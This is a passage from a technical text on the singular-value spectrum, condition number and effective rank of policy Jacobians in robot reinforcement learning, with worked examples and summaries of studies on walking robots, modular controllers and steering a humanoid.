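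The prediction holds only for small pushes near the state where the engineer computed the Jacobians. Suppose again that the action in the example can't exceed 1 in size. The linear prediction is exact for a push of length 2 along $v_1$. For a push of length 4, it gives a peak of 21.7 followed by recovery, but the state actually diverges. The second coordinate starts at 3.98, and no policy with that limit can recover from a value above 3.33.

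Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested experimentally whether a bad direction at one state is also bad at others, using policies that play Atari games from the screen image. These policies choose among a few discrete actions, so a small change in the image usually doesn't change the action, and the derivative of the chosen action is zero almost everywhere. Korkmaz therefore searched for a smallest change that alters the action at one random state, rather than computing a singular vector. Korkmaz then added this change, scaled to a fixed length, to every image in a different episode. The length was small enough that a random change of the same length hardly affected the score.

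Korkmaz reports that sensitive directions correlate strongly across states, and in several cases across different games. Policies trained to resist perturbations also shared sensitive directions with ordinarily trained policies. This suggests that a direction found at one state can be worth testing at others. But these results come from Atari games, where successive images are similar, and they may not hold for a robot whose feet make and break contact with the ground.

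### Effective rank

The spread of the singular values matters too. The condition number compares only the largest with the smallest, whereas the effective rank uses all of them. Divide each singular value by their sum, $p_i=\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, and compute

$$\operatorname{erank}(M)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

The sum is the entropy of the proportions $p_i$. If $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $k$. If one singular value dominates, the effective rank is close to $1$.

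| Singular values | Condition number | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.01 | 100 | 3.06 |
| 1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 100 | 1.18 |
| 100, 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 1.18 |

If the spectrum of a policy Jacobian is flat, the actions respond about equally to several independent observation directions. If it is steep, they respond mainly to one direction, and they change in nearly fixed proportions to one another. That direction may combine readings from every sensor on the robot, so a policy whose Jacobian has an effective rank of one can still use all of them.

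The last two rows of the table differ by a factor of 100 in size but have the same effective rank. Effective rank, like the singular values of $K$, doesn't depend on the sign of the feedback or on the plant, so it can't be used to test stability.

Another difficulty is that a policy has a different Jacobian at every state. Averaging the Jacobians and computing the effective rank of the average gives a single number, but that number can be too high or too low. Suppose that at one state only the first action responds, and only to the first sensor, while at another state only the second action responds, and only to the second sensor. Each Jacobian has an effective rank of one, but their average has an effective rank of two. Responses with opposite signs can instead cancel in the average and lower its effective rank.

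### Effective rank in walking robots

*Mind the Phase*, by Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed study of effective rank in robot policies. They used PPO to train walking policies, mainly on a simulated Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Each policy took 48 observations and set target positions for 12 joints, so its Jacobian has an effective rank of at most 12. They compared plain fully connected networks with SimBa, a design that normalises the observations and the signals between layers and adds shortcuts around blocks of layers.

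They computed effective ranks for three kinds of matrix. The rank of a weight matrix describes a layer's capacity, whether or not the policy uses it. The feature rank comes from stacking the network's last internal outputs for many observations and measures how varied those outputs are. Only the Jacobian rank describes how actions respond to observations. They averaged the Jacobians of 64 states at a time and took the median over 1,000 random draws.

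Over all states, the two designs had almost the same average Jacobian rank, 9.77 for SimBa and 9.85 for the plain networks. The designs differed when Tommaselli and colleagues separated states with at most one foot on the ground (swing) from those with at least three (stance). SimBa's rank was 1.36 higher in swing than in stance, compared with 0.11 for the plain networks. Each of the 15 SimBa policies had a larger difference than any of the 15 plain ones. The result also held for a pair of networks with similar numbers of parameters, where the difference was 1.32 for SimBa and 0.14 for the plain network.

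The size of the effect depends on the units used for the observations. The main analysis measures each observation in multiples of its standard deviation. In raw units, the differences are 0.30 and −0.08, which is not statistically significant with 15 policies each. Averaging may also contribute to the effect, because the one foot on the ground can be any of the four, whereas standing states resemble one another. Averaging is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since the plain networks were averaged in the same way.

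Tommaselli and colleagues compared Jacobian rank with jitter, the share of joint motion energy above 10 hertz, in ten policies trained for the real robot. In simulation, policies with higher rank tended to have lower jitter, with a rank correlation of −0.65. But the correlation was −0.10 among the plain networks and +0.40 among the SimBa networks, so the overall correlation mostly reflects the difference between the two designs. SimBa's jitter was lower by a factor of 2.2, or 1.4 if the smallest plain network is excluded. On the physical Spot, SimBa was also smoother on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

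Another problem with this correlation is that its Jacobian ranks come from training logs, which use normalised observations for SimBa and raw ones for the plain networks. On the flat-ground task, the logged ranks for the same network sizes averaged about 9.4 and 8.0. That gap disappeared in the separate analysis with common units and fresh states. The apparent link between rank and smoothness may therefore partly reflect a difference in units.

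The feature rank is no better as a general sign of quality. On flat ground, it was 17 to 24 higher for SimBa than for the plain networks on all three robots tested. In the environment for the real Spot, it averaged about 12 for SimBa and 21 for the plain networks, although motion was smoother with SimBa.

Tommaselli and colleagues also deliberately over-trained policies, by making PPO go through each batch of experience ten times, not five.

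| Network | Feature rank, 5 and 10 passes | Swing minus stance, 5 and 10 passes | Trotting reward, 5 and 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest plain network | 68 and 92 | 0.03 and 1.24 | 8.45 and 7.35 |
| Smallest SimBa | 95 and 113 | 0.80 and 1.10 | 7.16 and 7.22 |
| Largest SimBa tested | 92 and 121 | 1.10 and 1.11 | 8.34 and 8.20 |

Feature rank rose in every case without a matching gain in reward. The first row is also evidence against treating the swing–stance difference as a sign of health. The plain network acquired a difference like SimBa's, but its trotting reward fell, even though it followed the commanded speed more closely. Tommaselli and colleagues recommend plotting rank beside reward, tracking error and smoothness, and advise against choosing a policy by its rank.

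### Concentrating the spectrum on purpose

Training can aim for a steep spectrum. In *MeMo*, Tjandrasuwita, Xu and colleagues (2024) wanted controllers that roboticists could reuse when building a new robot from the same parts. A "boss" network receives observations from the whole robot and sends a signal to a module for each part, such as a leg. The module combines the signal with measurements from its own joints and sets the actuators. If five actuators work together to turn one lever, the boss should only have to specify the lever's angle. The module's Jacobian with respect to the boss's signal would then have one large singular value, and errors in other directions of the signal would hardly affect the actuator commands.

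They obtained this by adding random noise to the signal while the network learned to imitate an expert controller. If the module's Jacobian is $M$ and the noise $\eta$ has independent entries with variance $s^2$, the expected disturbance to the actuators is

$$\mathbb E\,\|M\eta\|^2=s^2\sum_i\sigma_i^2.$$

Training therefore pushes every singular value down, while imitation keeps the ones the task needs large. The boss can also send larger signals along the useful directions, so the noise matters less there.

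Tjandrasuwita and colleagues checked the result on a simulated six-legged robot, along 100 expert trajectories. They divided the singular values of each Jacobian by the largest, so that their plots would show concentration and not just shrinkage. Most of the divided values were close to one without noise and close to zero with it. Halving the noise's standard deviation weakened the effect.

The modules were also more useful for training new bosses. On a twelve-legged robot, a new boss with the old modules matched the final performance of the best competing method in half the training time or less. In another test, the modules were frozen and a new boss was trained for the original robot. It learned faster with modules trained with noise than with modules trained with a direct penalty on the size of the Jacobian. By the formula above, the two methods should be nearly equivalent for very small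 noise, but the noise here had a standard deviation of one. Part of its benefit may therefore come from larger changes in the signal, which the Jacobian doesn't describe.

These experiments measured learning speed in simulation, not stability. The steep spectrum also concerns only the boss's signal. A module could barely respond to most directions of that signal and still respond strongly to its own joints, and it is the response to the joints that enters the closed-loop Jacobian directly.

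### Steering through an uneven spectrum

A steep spectrum is an obstacle to precise control of a finished policy. In *Latent Jacobian Steer*, Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) wanted a pretrained controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid to perform tasks outside its training, such as lifting a shutter and walking under it, without changing its weights. The controller takes a command of 256 numbers and outputs 29 joint targets, so the Jacobian $M$ of the joint targets with respect to the command has 29 rows and 256 columns.

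Equal random changes to the command produce very unequal movements, because the change in the joint targets along $u_i$ is proportional to $\sigma_i$. To get a desired change $\Delta u$ in the joint targets, one could invert the Jacobian, but a small singular value would then call for an enormous change in the command. A damped inverse avoids this by limiting the size of the command change $\Delta z$ as well:

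$$\Delta z=M^{\mathsf T}(MM^{\mathsf T}+\lambda^2I)^{-1}\Delta u.$$

In terms of the SVD, a request of size one along $u_i$ leads to a command change of size $\sigma_i/(\sigma_i^2+\lambda^2)$ along $v_i$. The policy then carries out a fraction $\sigma_i^2/(\sigma_i^2+\lambda^2)$ of the request. With $\lambda=0.5$:

| Singular value | Command change, exact inverse | Command change, damped inverse | Fraction of request carried out |
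|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

The method tries many random changes to the joint targets, converts each to a command with the damped inverse, and simulates the results. It then concentrates further trials around the changes that performed best. Swaminathan and colleagues tested it on the shutter, a hurdle, and a door the robot had to open while carrying a cube, with ten searches per task.

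| Where the search drew its candidates | Tasks completed, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Joint targets, through the damped inverse | 20 |
| The same, with the joint axes rotated at random | 17 |
| Right singular vectors, without rescaling | 9 |
| All 256 directions of the command | 7 |
| A random set of 29 directions of the command | 0 |

The third row shows the effect of the spread alone. That search used exactly the directions to which the policy responds, but kept their unequal gains. It still succeeded on only three of ten shutters when its candidates were enlarged to move the joints as much as the damped inverse did. So the directions help, and evening out the gains helps further. When failed searches were allowed a retry, with candidates scored under randomised physics, the damped inverse completed all 30 tasks and the search over all 256 directions completed 22. An uneven spectrum therefore makes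 good commands harder, but often not impossible, to find.

All of this evidence is about steering. The search computed the Jacobian with the robot's observations held fixed, so the result contains no information about how the policy reacts to a disturbance.

### Conditioning and performance

The idea that a well-spread spectrum makes a better policy is older than these studies. In *Conditioning of Reinforcement Learning Agents and its Policy Regularization Application*, which first appeared in 2019, Asadulaev, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2020) describe their work as the first to study the condition number of reinforcement learning agents. They shifted the observations by a small $\delta$ and divided the change in the action by the size of $\delta$, which does not give the condition number. They penalised this ratio when it fell outside the range from 1 to 20, which they took from earlier work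 on image generators.

Such a ratio estimates the policy's gain in one direction, not the ratio of its largest gain to its smallest. It also contains no information about the plant. The stable policy $(0,-0.5)$ would always be penalised, because its gain never reaches 1. The policy $(0,5)$ has a gain within the range for most directions of $\delta$, but it multiplies errors in the second coordinate by 6.3 per step.

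Asadulaev and colleagues trained PPO agents on four simulated tasks with four sets of training parameters, using 30 agents for each combination. The best policies had the lowest penalty on the Humanoid task, but there was no clear relation on the four-legged Ant. They then added the penalty to the training loss. With PPO, the average reward fell from 107 to 19 on the one-legged Hopper and from 414 to 295 on Ant, but rose from 10 to 941 on HalfCheetah. With TRPO, an older, related algorithm, the average reward rose on six of eight tasks, though by less than 3% on two of those six. These results are too uneven to support a general rule, and even consistent gains in reward wouldn't establish stability, because the simulations were undisturbed.

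A robot arm shows more directly why good conditioning isn't enough. In *Analyzing Neural Jacobian Methods in Applications of Visual Servoing and Kinematic Control*, Przystupa, Dehghan and colleagues (2021) trained networks to estimate the Jacobian of the map from an arm's seven joint angles to the position of its hand. The controller inverts this matrix to decide how to move the joints. In the harder of two simulated tasks, which required the right position and orientation, the learned Jacobians were generally better conditioned than the true one. But the best learned method reached 68% of the targets, while the true Jacobian reached 85%.

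One learned method beat the true Jacobian for nearby targets, by 90% to 82%, which Przystupa and colleagues attribute to better conditioning. For distant targets, where training data were scarce, accuracy mattered more than conditioning. A matrix that reverses every direction has a perfect condition number of one, but a controller that inverts it will drive the hand away from the target. Przystupa and colleagues therefore also checked whether the true Jacobian times the inverse of the learned one was positive definite. If it is, the hand initially moves towards the target. Arms that met this condition throughout a run ended closer to their targets on average.

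### Useful invariance or lost responsiveness?

A policy with a low effective rank ignores many directions in observation space. Some of this is unavoidable, because with 48 observations and 12 actions, at least 36 independent directions have no effect on the actions at any given state. Whether ignoring a direction matters depends on what happens to an error in that direction, which can't be determined from the spectrum of $K$.

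The latent states $x_2$ and $x_1-5x_2$ from the previous section correspond to two such policies. The policy $(0,-0.5)$ ignores $(1,0)$, which is a useful invariance because errors in that direction shrink without control. The policy $(0.1,-0.5)$ ignores $(5,1)$, the one direction that needs control, where errors grow by 30% per step. Both policies have an effective rank of one, and their singular values are almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.51. Reward can easily fail to distinguish them too. An error of 0.001 in the second policy's ignored direction takes 27 steps to grow to a size of one, so a short test that starts close to the goal would not reveal the problem.

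Low rank did accompany failure in one example from Tommaselli and colleagues. When they removed the shortcuts from their four-block SimBa network, its feature rank fell from 79 to 6 and its Jacobian rank from 9.3 to 4.9, while the error in tracking the commanded speed rose from 0.4 to 2.1 metres per second. This was only one training run, and it counts as a failure because of the poor tracking, not the low rank.

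To distinguish the two cases, an engineer can measure how the whole loop responds to errors along the ignored directions. The columns of $V_0$ are the right singular vectors of $K$ with negligible singular values, expressed as changes in the physical state. The engineer can compute the singular values of $J^tV_0$ for increasing $t$, or of $T_tV_0$ along a moving trajectory, where $T_t$ is the multi-step Jacobian. If these singular values shrink toward zero, ignoring those directions does no harm near that state or trajectory. If they keep growing, the policy lacks a response that the plant requires. In a simulator without derivatives, small pushes along the columns of $V_0$ give nearly the same information.

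For a walking robot, the engineer should follow these errors for at least a full stride, because a policy may leave a sideways lean uncorrected while one foot is in the air and correct it when the foot lands. A low rank in one phase of the gait can therefore be harmless if the next phase removes the error.
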